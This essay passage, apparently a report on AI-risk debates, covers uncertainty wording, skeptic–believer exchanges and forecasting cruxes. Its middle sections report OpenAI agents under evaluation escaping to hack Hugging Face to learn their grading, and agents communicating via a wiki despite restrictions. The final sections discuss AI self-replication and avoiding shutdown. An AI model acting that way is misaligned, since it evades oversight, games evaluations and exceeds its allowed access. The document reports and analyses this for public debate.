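Drug warnings have a similar problem. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen found that people thought harmful side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the benefits a product was supposed to have.

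The word "possible" is just as imprecise. In a lecture, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) describes a class exercise about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When asked to complete "it is possible to win…", 80 percent of the students wrote $1,000. They also wrote $1,000 to complete "it is almost impossible to win…".

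Another of Teigen's examples supports the complaint that vague warnings can't turn out wrong. One forecaster says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20, and another says it is "not quite certain" that it will. Two-thirds of the people Teigen asked thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told a different group that the price had reached $20, and two-thirds of them said the first forecaster had been more right. The forecaster who said "possible" got more credit for a weaker prediction, and would not have been wrong if the price had stayed below $20.

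The word "unlikely" has the opposite fault. According to Teigen, people tend to disregard improbable events that scientists call "unlikely" and give more attention to those described as having "a low probability". One reason may be that "unlikely" suggests a lower probability than the speaker means. Juanchich et al. report that people used it for outcomes beyond the maximum, which had a 0 percent chance. "There's a small chance of extinction" and "extinction is unlikely" could both mean 2 percent, but the first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance. Someone who wants to avoid steering the listener can give both numbers, a 2 percent chance that it happens and a 98 percent chance that it doesn't.

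Blunt speakers can also be too emphatic. Teigen and Marie Juanchich found that people trusted a plain statement more than the same statement introduced with "it is certain that", perhaps because the added words suggest that somebody has doubted it.

None of these experiments tested the word "if". In 2003 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Simon Handley and David Over asked people how likely it was that simple conditionals about a pack of cards were true. Many considered only the cards that fitted the "if" part and judged how often the "then" part held among them, which is the conditional probability. But a large minority gave the probability that both parts were true, as though "if" meant "and". A skeptic who reads a conditional warning about AI that way will take it as a forecast, even if the speaker didn't intend one. Cards are much simpler than superintelligence, so we don't know how common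 this reading would be with warnings about AI.

### Numbers cost less trust than vague words

Speakers may fear that a figure with a range looks weaker than a general phrase. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with four online experiments on 4,249 people in total and then one on 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

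Across the online experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by only 0.15. The sentence lowered trust in the people behind the figure by 0.21, and the range hardly lowered it at all. The pattern held for migration statistics, a contested subject, whatever participants thought of immigration. Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" did not make participants see a figure as less certain, so a speaker can't rely on such words to convey doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* covers two later studies in which unquantified uncertainty again lowered trust in the information more than a range did.

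These experiments concerned facts about the present, such as unemployment, which statisticians could in principle check by counting everyone. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2030, but research on scientific claims in general covers predictions too. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and separates four kinds of uncertainty: gaps in knowledge, numerical ranges and probabilities, disagreement among experts, and the general possibility that scientific conclusions will change. Disagreement accounted for most of the harmful effects on belief and credibility, and never had a helpful one. Gustafson and Rice report that numerical ranges and probabilities either helped or made no difference, although they also describe a 1995 study in which ranges lowered ratings of expertise while raising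 trust.

Newer work finds smaller and less consistent effects. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. Technical uncertainty, which includes ranges and probabilities, did not affect credibility but made attitudes slightly less favorable, by 0.15 standard deviations. That category also included phrases like "somewhat higher or lower", which may explain part of the drop. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found no overall effect on trust in the source across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. Most of those studies used fictitious communicators, so they can't show how a real campaigner's reputation changes over several years. In a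 single message, at least, admitting uncertainty seems to pose little risk to trust, though it may slightly reduce agreement.

Skeptics may respond to stated uncertainty differently from other listeners. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, proposed that stated uncertainty lowers trust most when the evidence agrees with what a person already thinks. If it also raises trust when the evidence contradicts a person's beliefs, a capability skeptic would trust an uncertain warning about AI more than a confident one, while people who are already worried would trust the confident one more.

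Disagreement among experts is the hardest kind of uncertainty for a speaker on AI risk to handle, because there is a great deal of it and hiding it would be dishonest. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a commentary from October 2025, describes a Canadian experiment that offers some encouragement. The experiment concerned an invented microbe in tap water whose dangers were in dispute. Participants trusted the government marginally more when it called the microbe a potential risk and recommended precautions.

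### A test of candor

A listener can check any warning of this kind for four things: a probability for the "if", a date, an observation that would count against the claim, and the action the speaker wants. With a date and an observation, the claim can fail. The probability makes it harder to slide between "might" and "will", and shows people like Soares what the speaker really thinks. The action reveals whether the speaker would make the companies do anything they'd rather not. This message contains none of the four:

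> AI still gets plenty of things wrong, and nobody knows exactly where it's heading. But if capabilities keep improving, we could one day face systems that are very hard to control. That's why it's so important to take the risks seriously.

Nothing in it is false. But "one day" never ends, "could" fits any chance above zero, and a company can agree to take risks seriously while it prepares its next release. The speaker may have a remote possibility in mind or may lie awake over it, and the listener can't tell which. A candid version, with invented numbers, might be:

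> I think there's about a 40 percent chance (*probability*) that by the end of 2030 (*date*) companies will have built AI that outdoes any human team at research, planning and hacking. If they do, I'd put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent, which makes 4 percent overall. Those are my own judgments, and many experts would call them too high. If the best systems at the end of 2028 still can't finish half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a month, I'll cut the 40 percent to 10 (*observation*). If they can, I'll raise it to 60. Either way, I want a law now that requires companies, before they build such a system, to show outside inspectors that they can control it (*action*).

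The two revised figures follow from how likely the speaker thinks AI is to fail the month-long tasks at the end of 2028. Suppose the speaker puts that chance at 10 percent if AI is going to reach the stated level by 2030, and at 60 percent if it isn't. Out of 100 possible futures, AI reaches the level in 40 and fails the 2028 test in 4 of those. It falls short in the other 60 and fails the test in 36 of those. If AI fails in 2028, 40 possible futures remain, and it reaches the level in 4 of them, or 10 percent. If it passes, 60 remain, and it reaches the level in 36 of them, or 60 percent.

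An observation counts against a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is false. So anyone who would become more worried after a success has to become less worried after a failure. The deadline in the example is fair because, even at the slower pace METR has measured since 2019, AI would reach month-long tasks about eight months before it. The promise is useful only if somebody can measure such long tasks reliably by the deadline.

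Some skeptics will see the probability estimate itself as hype. Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) describes a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna argue that such estimates rest on fantasy rather than data and distract powerful people from actual victims, such as Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters because of a faulty face recognition match.

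Such a wide spread suggests that the people in the room had no shared method for producing the numbers, which is a good reason to present a probability as a judgment and say what would change it. Speakers who are very unsure can give a range, such as 5 to 60 percent, or say that they can't put a number on it. Both are more candid than saying "could", because they show the listener how unsure the speaker is.

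A message can pass this test and still be wrong. Someone who gives a 95 percent chance of doom by next June, promises to recant if it doesn't happen, and demands that every data center close would pass. A blunt message can also fail, as "AI will kill us all" does because it includes no date or request. The test shows only what a speaker has committed to, which a listener needs to know before weighing the evidence.

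Skeptics make forecasts too, and believers can ask them the same questions. Salvaggio calls the evidence for AGI flimsy but doesn't name a result that would make it stronger. Someone who expects AI to stall could say how likely a stall is, by when they expect it, which rules it would make unnecessary, and what an AI system would have to do to prove the forecast wrong.

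## What happens when skeptics are asked what would change their minds?

When a skeptic answers this question, both sides know what evidence to look for. In April 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published a conversation in which Cotra and Narayanan discussed possible future evidence, and Narayanan said almost all of it would change his mind. By December 2026 events had partly met three of the five main conditions. Narayanan had changed his mind about some things, notably how fast AI would get better at hacking, but he still expected AI's effects on the world to be gradual.

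Narayanan and Cotra were arguing about what Narayanan calls a speed limit on AI development. The limit is that an agent that books travel or drives a car has to fail at real tasks inside real organizations before it can learn to handle difficult cases. This takes time, and few people want to be the test subjects. Cotra thought that AI might do most of this learning in games, simulations and the offices of AI companies, and already be able to adapt when it is used elsewhere.

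| Observation | Narayanan's answer in April 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell | "Super convincing" | Not met |
| A general personal assistant that works out of the box | "A big shift" | Partly met |
| Skills that transfer from simulations to messy real tasks | A point against the speed limit | Not met |
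| AI companies deferring widely to AI in their own work | "Really strong evidence" | Partly met |
| Cyberattack gaining on defense as AI improves | Would show that some level of AI may be too dangerous to build yet | Partly met |

Neither of them set a threshold or named a judge, so Narayanan could reasonably dispute any of these verdicts.

### The expensive agent and the personal assistant

Cotra wanted early evidence of what future agents could do. If a small team could build an agent that planned a wedding reliably by triple-checking every step, it would show that reliability was achievable, even if nobody could afford the agent yet. Narayanan agreed, because he didn't expect cost to remain an obstacle for long. But he had seen no evidence that more computing power alone would make agents reliable.

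Narayanan's explanation was that an AI system can be capable of a task without doing it reliably, and that this matters most when errors have serious consequences. A mistake in a research summary wastes a few minutes of the reader's time, while a ticket for the wrong day may cost hundreds of dollars. Cotra suspected that agents instead lacked one or two specific abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from a handful of examples. Once those abilities reached human level, reliability might improve across all tasks at once. Narayanan conceded that the improvement did not logically have to be slow.

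In the Google team's exam of easy questions, extra reasoning made one model far more reliable on mathematics and rules but barely helped with pictures. So extra computing can improve reliability on some tasks. But planning a wedding involves hundreds of decisions and depends on people who may not respond, and no published test appears to show an agent handling that kind of work dependably, however much computing it uses.

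Cotra then offered a more extreme example: a fairly general assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights and that Narayanan would want to use. Narayanan said he and many others would use it. The obstacles he listed were unreliability, missing context, cost and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack the agent. He said that if developers overcame all of them within a year or two, even for one application, he would significantly change his assessment.

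Such assistants did arrive before the end of 2026. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September for subscribers to its more expensive plans, and on December 2 opened them to people paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) reports that the agents can browse the web unprompted, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

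These products do what Cotra described, and plenty of people want to try them. It is harder to tell whether they work well enough. Ten million new accounts may include many people who tried Muse once, and the figure doesn't measure how often Muse buys the wrong thing. Better evidence would be the error rate on purchases, or the share of users who let an agent spend money without approving each payment. The condition also includes whether Narayanan would want one himself, which only he can report.

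The timing partly supports both of their views. Narayanan recalled that people expected working agents within a week of GPT-4's release in March 2023. Dots arrived three and a half years later. That is much slower than the enthusiasts expected, but much faster than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take to spread through the economy.

### Learning outside the world

Narayanan told Cotra that the most convincing evidence against a speed limit would be any real-world skill that developers had created purely or mostly in a laboratory. He suggested driving, wedding planning, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. Another test was whether a model could become fluent in a language it had never seen, using only a phrasebook. Cotra knew of a similar study but found it unsatisfying because it didn't really measure fluency.

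Cotra pointed out a practical problem with this condition. Outsiders can't tell whether a skill transferred unless they know what the system trained on, and AI companies don't tell them, so a company could meet the condition without anyone else finding out.

The nearest public case is the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents, still under evaluation, reached the internet and hacked the company to find out how OpenAI was grading them. They did this without long on-the-job training at Hugging Face. But hacking is about the easiest skill to transfer from a laboratory to the real world, since software runs the same way in both and an attacker can tell at once whether an attack has worked. An angry client describing a dispute with a landlord is harder to simulate. AI seems to lag at physical work as well. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast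 debate from November, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which suggests it could not yet do so.

### AI inside AI companies

Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to build better AI. She asked Narayanan to imagine a crystal ball that showed AI systems inside those companies becoming team leaders, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money, and asked whether this would change his view of how suddenly the effects might reach everyone else.

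Narayanan said he would change his mind substantially if AI companies quickly handed over decisions to AI across many kinds of work. He already expected companies in general to hand over more and more decisions, and compared this to their dependence on the internet, but he expected it to take decades. He also said that looking inside the AI companies would itself help to make progress continuous, since the public would get a warning. It would also supply the real-world measure he wanted when he made his comparison with aliens. Both of them supported rules requiring more transparency.

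METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic gives a limited and unclear view of what the crystal ball would show. METR estimated that research there had sped up, but a laboratory could work twice as fast while people still made every important decision, so the estimate can't show whether AI is choosing suppliers or leading teams. At OpenAI and Google, internal figures implied that AI could reliably handle only short research tasks, which is evidence against broad deference to AI there. The estimated speedup therefore meets the condition only partly, at most.

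### Attack and defense

Cotra asked whether there was any level of AI capability that humanity would be better off not building, at least until it had taken precautions that might take years. Narayanan replied that he would believe in such a level if he saw attackers gaining on defenders in cybersecurity as AI improved. In April 2025, he saw no sign of this and thought cybersecurity was in "a pretty good place".

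He knew the usual argument that attackers have the advantage because a system may have a million points to probe and only one needs to be weak. He answered that defenders can automate their probing too, and can build several layers so that one weakness isn't fatal. He wanted someone to measure the balance between attackers and defenders, using as a model the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, that ended in 2016. AI systems competed against one another, and each had to defend a complex system continuously and react in seconds.

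By September 2026 he was much less comfortable. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that better agents could plausibly upset the balance. They were not yet certain, but thought widespread AI-driven attacks might become possible soon enough to require urgent action.

Examples from that autumn point both ways. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) describes an intrusion at one company in which AI helped attackers do about two weeks of human work in under ten hours. At Hugging Face, investigators reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), an essay hostile to the campaigners, notes that security experts using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about two-thirds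 of the web, before any attackers were known to have done so.

The PHP case is less reassuring than it looks. AI sped up the search for flaws, which attackers and defenders both have to do, but only the defenders then had to repair millions of websites. Several European governments took sites offline while they repaired them. But a handful of incidents can't establish a trend, and none provides the measurement Narayanan had asked for, of attackers and defenders in the same contest. He now thinks the danger he said he would watch for is plausible, so his condition is partly met.

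Cotra also asked what policy Narayanan would support if a randomized trial found that AI could talk high school students through making smallpox. He said he would rather control the materials and check customers' identities, and he hoped that earlier tests would give warning. When Cotra insisted that, in this scenario, they had not, he accepted that "some version of a pause" might be justified, provided that the trial was compelling and a pause would keep the capability from attackers. A pause would not do that if freely downloadable models were just as good. His answer is more useful than a simple yes because he identified the facts the policy would depend on.

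### What Narayanan changed, and what stayed the same

Narayanan also changed his mind about some things Cotra had not asked about. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not while companies are developing it. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and other OpenAI agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. A year after the guide, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had paid too little attention to the dangers of development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, because they had underplayed how unevenly it advances across fields.

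However, nobody has publicly shown an AI wedding planner trained in simulation, or a dependable one at any price, so Narayanan can keep believing in the speed limit without breaking his word. It would be unfair to call him stubborn for this, or to treat his continued belief as evidence that asking him what would change his mind failed.

His position on self-improving AI has shifted subtly. The 2025 guide said that its account of how technology affects society would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the account was correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of a possible cause. The two statements are compatible, since AI might improve itself without any sudden break. But the later one names a development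 that could overturn the account, which makes it easier to test.

Narayanan was not conceding the main point. He told the audience that he took self-improvement seriously but wasn't losing much sleep over it, and that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also rejected the label "AI skeptic", comparing AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution. It is unclear how his remark about milestones fits with his answer to Cotra. If broad deference to AI inside the companies would substantially change his view of how suddenly the effects will come, then at least one possible laboratory development matters a great deal. Perhaps he would then expect faster change but still think people had years to adapt.

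Kapoor and Narayanan also say that the year's incidents support their belief in continuity, the idea that smaller failures will give warning of larger ones. The agents misbehaved while they were still bad at covering their tracks and far from able to cause serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. This is reasonable evidence that some warnings come early, but weaker evidence that all of them will, because agents that covered their tracks well would be missing from the record.

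Narayanan had told Cotra that if no early warning came, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't done enough of the right kinds of measurement. That may be true, but it lets people keep believing in continuity whatever happens. If a serious failure came without warning, they could say that better measurement would have revealed it. To make their belief testable, they would have to say now which measurements are good enough.

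### Testing a whole worldview

Narayanan also criticized more generally how people test predictions about AI. Forecasters like questions with clear yes-or-no answers, such as those on the forecasting site Metaculus, but these tend to be very narrow. He argued that a claim too vague for this format, such as "The external world limits the speed of AI development", can still be tested. He proposed that each side describe its worldview, choose a set of indicators, gather the data, and use human judgment to decide which worldview fits better.

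This is sensible because a single indicator rarely distinguishes two worldviews well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five events has a 60 percent chance of happening if Cotra is right and a 30 percent chance if Narayanan is. An observer who starts undecided should be 67 percent confident in Cotra's view after seeing one event happen, and 97 percent confident if all five do. If three happen and two don't, the observer should be 72 percent confident, not much more than after one, so a mixed record like the one in the table above leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

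The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, which they often aren't. For example, Dots and Muse both appeared around September 2026. Rival companies watch each other closely, so two new assistants are not much stronger evidence than one.

An indicator's meaning can also change as people adapt. Cotra mentioned a proposal to track the share of live software issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that AI solves. Once AI can fix a type of bug, programmers will use it for every bug of that type, leaving only the issues AI can't solve. AI could therefore improve a lot while its measured share barely changed. Narayanan made a similar point about running a company, where success means outperforming competitors who may be using the same AI.

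"What 2026 looks like", a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo, who later led the work on "AI 2027", shows how judging many predictions together can help. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say those about the effects on society were mostly wrong, even in direction. They have an interest in that verdict because it supports their theory, but they add that Kokotajlo conceded the point about society. Scoring the whole essay as right or wrong would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of prediction.

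The method's weakness is its reliance on human judgment. Someone who decides after the event which indicators mattered can defend almost any worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor make this easier by saying that the core of their thesis is its account of cause and effect, not any specific impact, and that many readers find it nearly a tautology. Such a thesis can survive many failed predictions. The two sides could reduce the problem by choosing the indicators and their weights beforehand and having someone else do the scoring.

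### A challenge instead of a question

The exchange between Alexander and Pinker began very differently on September 20, 2026, when Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had spent enough time calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous". He challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake and an audience vote.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) politely declined to debate. He called debates of that kind "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reward clever insults and depend on who is in the audience. He apologized for any offense and praised Alexander's integrity, but still called most of the doom scenarios preposterous, adding that an attack on an idea is not an attack on a person. He also asked whether bets shouldn't be about verifiable predictions instead of an audience's reaction, which left an opening for the sort of question Cotra had asked.

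In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonorable and wanted to watch him squirm. He still promised to answer Pinker's four arguments, one of which was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. In Pinker's view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

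Much of Alexander's reply to that argument was a history of Pinker's doubts. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes earlier emails in which Pinker was more impressed by the blunders of the language model GPT-3, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. One blunder involved adding one trophy to two. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did. In a 2023 interview, Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander noted that by the autumn of 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow.

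This record should reduce anyone's confidence in Pinker's forecasts of what AI can't do, but it doesn't refute everything he said. Alexander argued that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop at any particular point, including just below human ability. That is fair, but if we don't know where progress will stop, we also don't know when AI would pass human ability. And a model can improve at hundreds of tasks and still need experiments to learn anything new about the world.

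Pinker's claim about observation and experiment is close to Narayanan's speed limit, and Alexander could have asked about it as Cotra did. He could have asked what an AI would have to discover, and with how few new experiments, before Pinker agreed that the need for observation did not slow it much. An answer would have given them something to check in a year or two.

Pinker replied at much greater length in November 2026, and scrutinized his opponent's forecasts in turn. Alexander was a coauthor of "AI 2027", in which a superintelligence wipes out humanity in 2030. When it was published, "AI 2027" had 2027 as the single most likely year, and Pinker pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away. He did mention that the coauthors' median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be an unlikely one, just as seven is the most likely total of two dice but comes up only one time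 in six. A forecast for 2027 also could not yet be wrong when Pinker wrote.

Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in which the novelist referees the dispute, quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Its fictional Rand also points out that both men consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban. They had written thousands of words to each other but had not disagreed about what most listeners would be asked to support.

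Cotra's questions left readers a list of future events to watch for, while the letters mostly left a list of embarrassing past statements. These two exchanges can't show that asking works better than challenging, because the people were different and Narayanan may have been readier to reconsider no matter who spoke to him. He and Kapoor later wrote a joint article with "AI 2027" authors.

### The same question for the person who asks it

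Even Cotra's questions were mostly one-sided. She proposed evidence that would make Narayanan more worried, and he never asked what would make her less worried. A skeptic in such a conversation may feel that only the skeptic's views are being tested.

Cotra did give part of an answer without being asked. Cotra hoped that AI would turn out to need billions of pieces of data for each job, because then the serious harms would first appear in smaller forms and people would have many chances to fix them. If that is how AI develops, Cotra has a reason to worry less. What was missing was an amount and a date. A speaker who wanted to be even-handed could supply both before asking for anything:

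> If at the end of 2028 AI agents still need months of practice inside each company before they can do its work, I'll move toward your view that the effects will be gradual. What would you have to see by then to move toward mine?

The November debate reported by Patel came closer to this. Kokotajlo, the more worried of the two, gave a better than even chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would leave AI more competent than any human expert, and he expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil gave the explosion about a 20 percent chance, and his median date for full automation was 2040. But he expected AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by 2027, as well as do laundry. Both men's forecasts can be checked on known dates. They also agreed that the world needs a serious plan whichever probability is right, so they could discuss what to do without first agreeing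 on the odds.

If superintelligence doesn't arrive by the date a forecaster like Kokotajlo gives, the forecaster can honestly name a later one, though this will look to a skeptic like moving the goalposts. But the forecaster also has to be visibly less alarmed about the near future. Suppose somebody gives superintelligence a 40 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, and 45 percent later or never. If 2027 ends without it, 60 of the original 100 points remain, and 15 of them are on 2028, so the chance of superintelligence before 2029 has fallen from 55 percent to 25. A skeptic who has named conditions of their own is entitled to ask for that reduction, and will get it more easily if the forecaster wrote it down before 2027 began.

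## How far can agreed test questions narrow the disagreement?

A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, suggests that agreed test questions would not narrow the disagreement very far. FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk and asked them to find questions that would have answers by 2030 and might change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. By the researchers' scoring, the best of these for bringing the two sides together would probably close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair.

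### Eight weeks of argument

The project followed a larger tournament in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's views much. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and had too little time to absorb them.

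So FRI tried again with fewer people and more support. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a long report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

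The two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes together. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
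|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Average skeptic | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Average concerned participant | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median rose while their average fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six credited events outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of them went from 60 to 30 percent partly for that reason. Some skeptics changed their estimates in response to the discussions, and others did so for more mundane reasons, such as noticing that a collapse would count even if the last people died after 2100.

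Researchers who work with a rival on a joint study often keep their views too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave complicated answers. Scholars in such projects can usually look at new data together, but FRI's participants had only arguments and the news because most of their questions won't have answers until 2030.

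### How to score a crux

For each promising question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of an existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated what probability of catastrophe each person should assign if the answer was "no".

They used these numbers to calculate a "value of information", which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer to a question. It depends on how much each answer would change the person's view and how likely each answer is, so a question about a shocking but very improbable event scores low. A question whose answer revealed whether AI causes a catastrophe would score 100 percent.

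Most real questions score far lower than one might guess. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 percent if it did and lower it to 15.7 percent if it didn't. This question scores only about 2 percent, though it sounds useful, and the best questions scored about the same for the median concerned participant.

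A separate score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much two people's disagreement should shrink once they both know the answer. It can be negative, because some answers increase disagreement.

### Why the two sides have to expect different answers

Nobody can consistently expect their own estimate to rise. A person who thinks that next year's evidence will, on balance, make them more worried should be more worried already. Today's estimate therefore has to equal the average of the possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is:

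P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe, given yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe, given no)

Here is an invented example in which a "yes" is the alarming answer:

| | Concerned person | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk today | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Chance of a "yes" | 60% | 10% | |
| Risk after a "yes" | 35% | 5.5% | 29.5 points |
| Risk after a "no" | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

Both people's estimates are consistent. The concerned person's weighted average is 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 10 = 25, and the skeptic's is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.

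If both people had given "yes" the same probability, neither could expect the gap to narrow. Each person's estimate would stay the same on average, so the average gap would still be 24 points, or larger if some answer would make the skeptic the more worried of the two. The expected gap shrinks only because they disagree about how likely a "yes" is. The skeptic expects it to fall to 0.1 × 29.5 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 11.5 points, while the concerned person expects it to fall only to 0.6 × 29.5 + 0.4 × 9.5 = 21.5.

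The two figures differ because each person expects the other's estimate to move. The skeptic thinks a "no" is very likely and will reassure the concerned person, while the concerned person thinks a "yes" is likely and will worry the skeptic. Each expects the disagreement to narrow by the difference between the chances the two people give a "yes", multiplied by the gap between the other person's two possible estimates. That is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 points for the skeptic and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points for the concerned person.

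To narrow their disagreement, two people need a test question on which they expect different answers, and at least one of them has to care about the result. The concerned person must also be the one who thinks the alarming answer is more likely. If the skeptic thinks it more likely, they should expect to end up further apart.

The averaging rule also limits how far a strong skeptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can assign at most a 10 percent chance to ever raising that estimate to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already contributes the full 0.1 percent to the average. So a skeptic who says "I'll probably still be a skeptic in 2030" is being consistent and may still be open to evidence.

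### The best crux they found

The strongest shared crux, on autonomous replication, was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could acquire resources, plan how to copy themselves, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25 percent chance, and the median skeptic 1 percent. Of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, this question would remove the most disagreement for 49, counting both a quick and a more careful version of it. The runner-up was best for seven.

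Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a middling pair, whom they call Yael and Blake:

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptic) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at the time | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Risk after a "yes" | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a "no" | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two estimates of the chance of a "yes" into a compromise of about 22 percent and reported that the gap should fall to 21.48 points. Using that compromise to average the gaps expected after a "yes" and a "no" gives about 21.7. The figures differ because the researchers' score measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent can count for more than one from 15 to 18 percent. Disagreement shrinks by 5.35 percent on that scale, and the researchers reduced the original gap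 of 22.7 points by the same percentage. By either calculation, the best crux should narrow the gap by about one point.

Blake and Yael should also expect different amounts of narrowing. The expected gap falls to 20.9 points by Blake's odds but stays at 22.7 by Yael's, because Blake would hardly change position whatever the answer was. The invented crux would narrow the disagreement much more, by about half on the researchers' own scale, because the pair in that example differ far more about the answer and the skeptic would respond to it.

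This crux would narrow the disagreement mainly if self-copying AI doesn't appear, because years without any sign of it would reassure the concerned participants a little. A "yes" would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent, yet it would leave Blake and Yael almost eight percentage points further apart. Two people who agree on a test like this should know beforehand that the alarming result may widen their disagreement.

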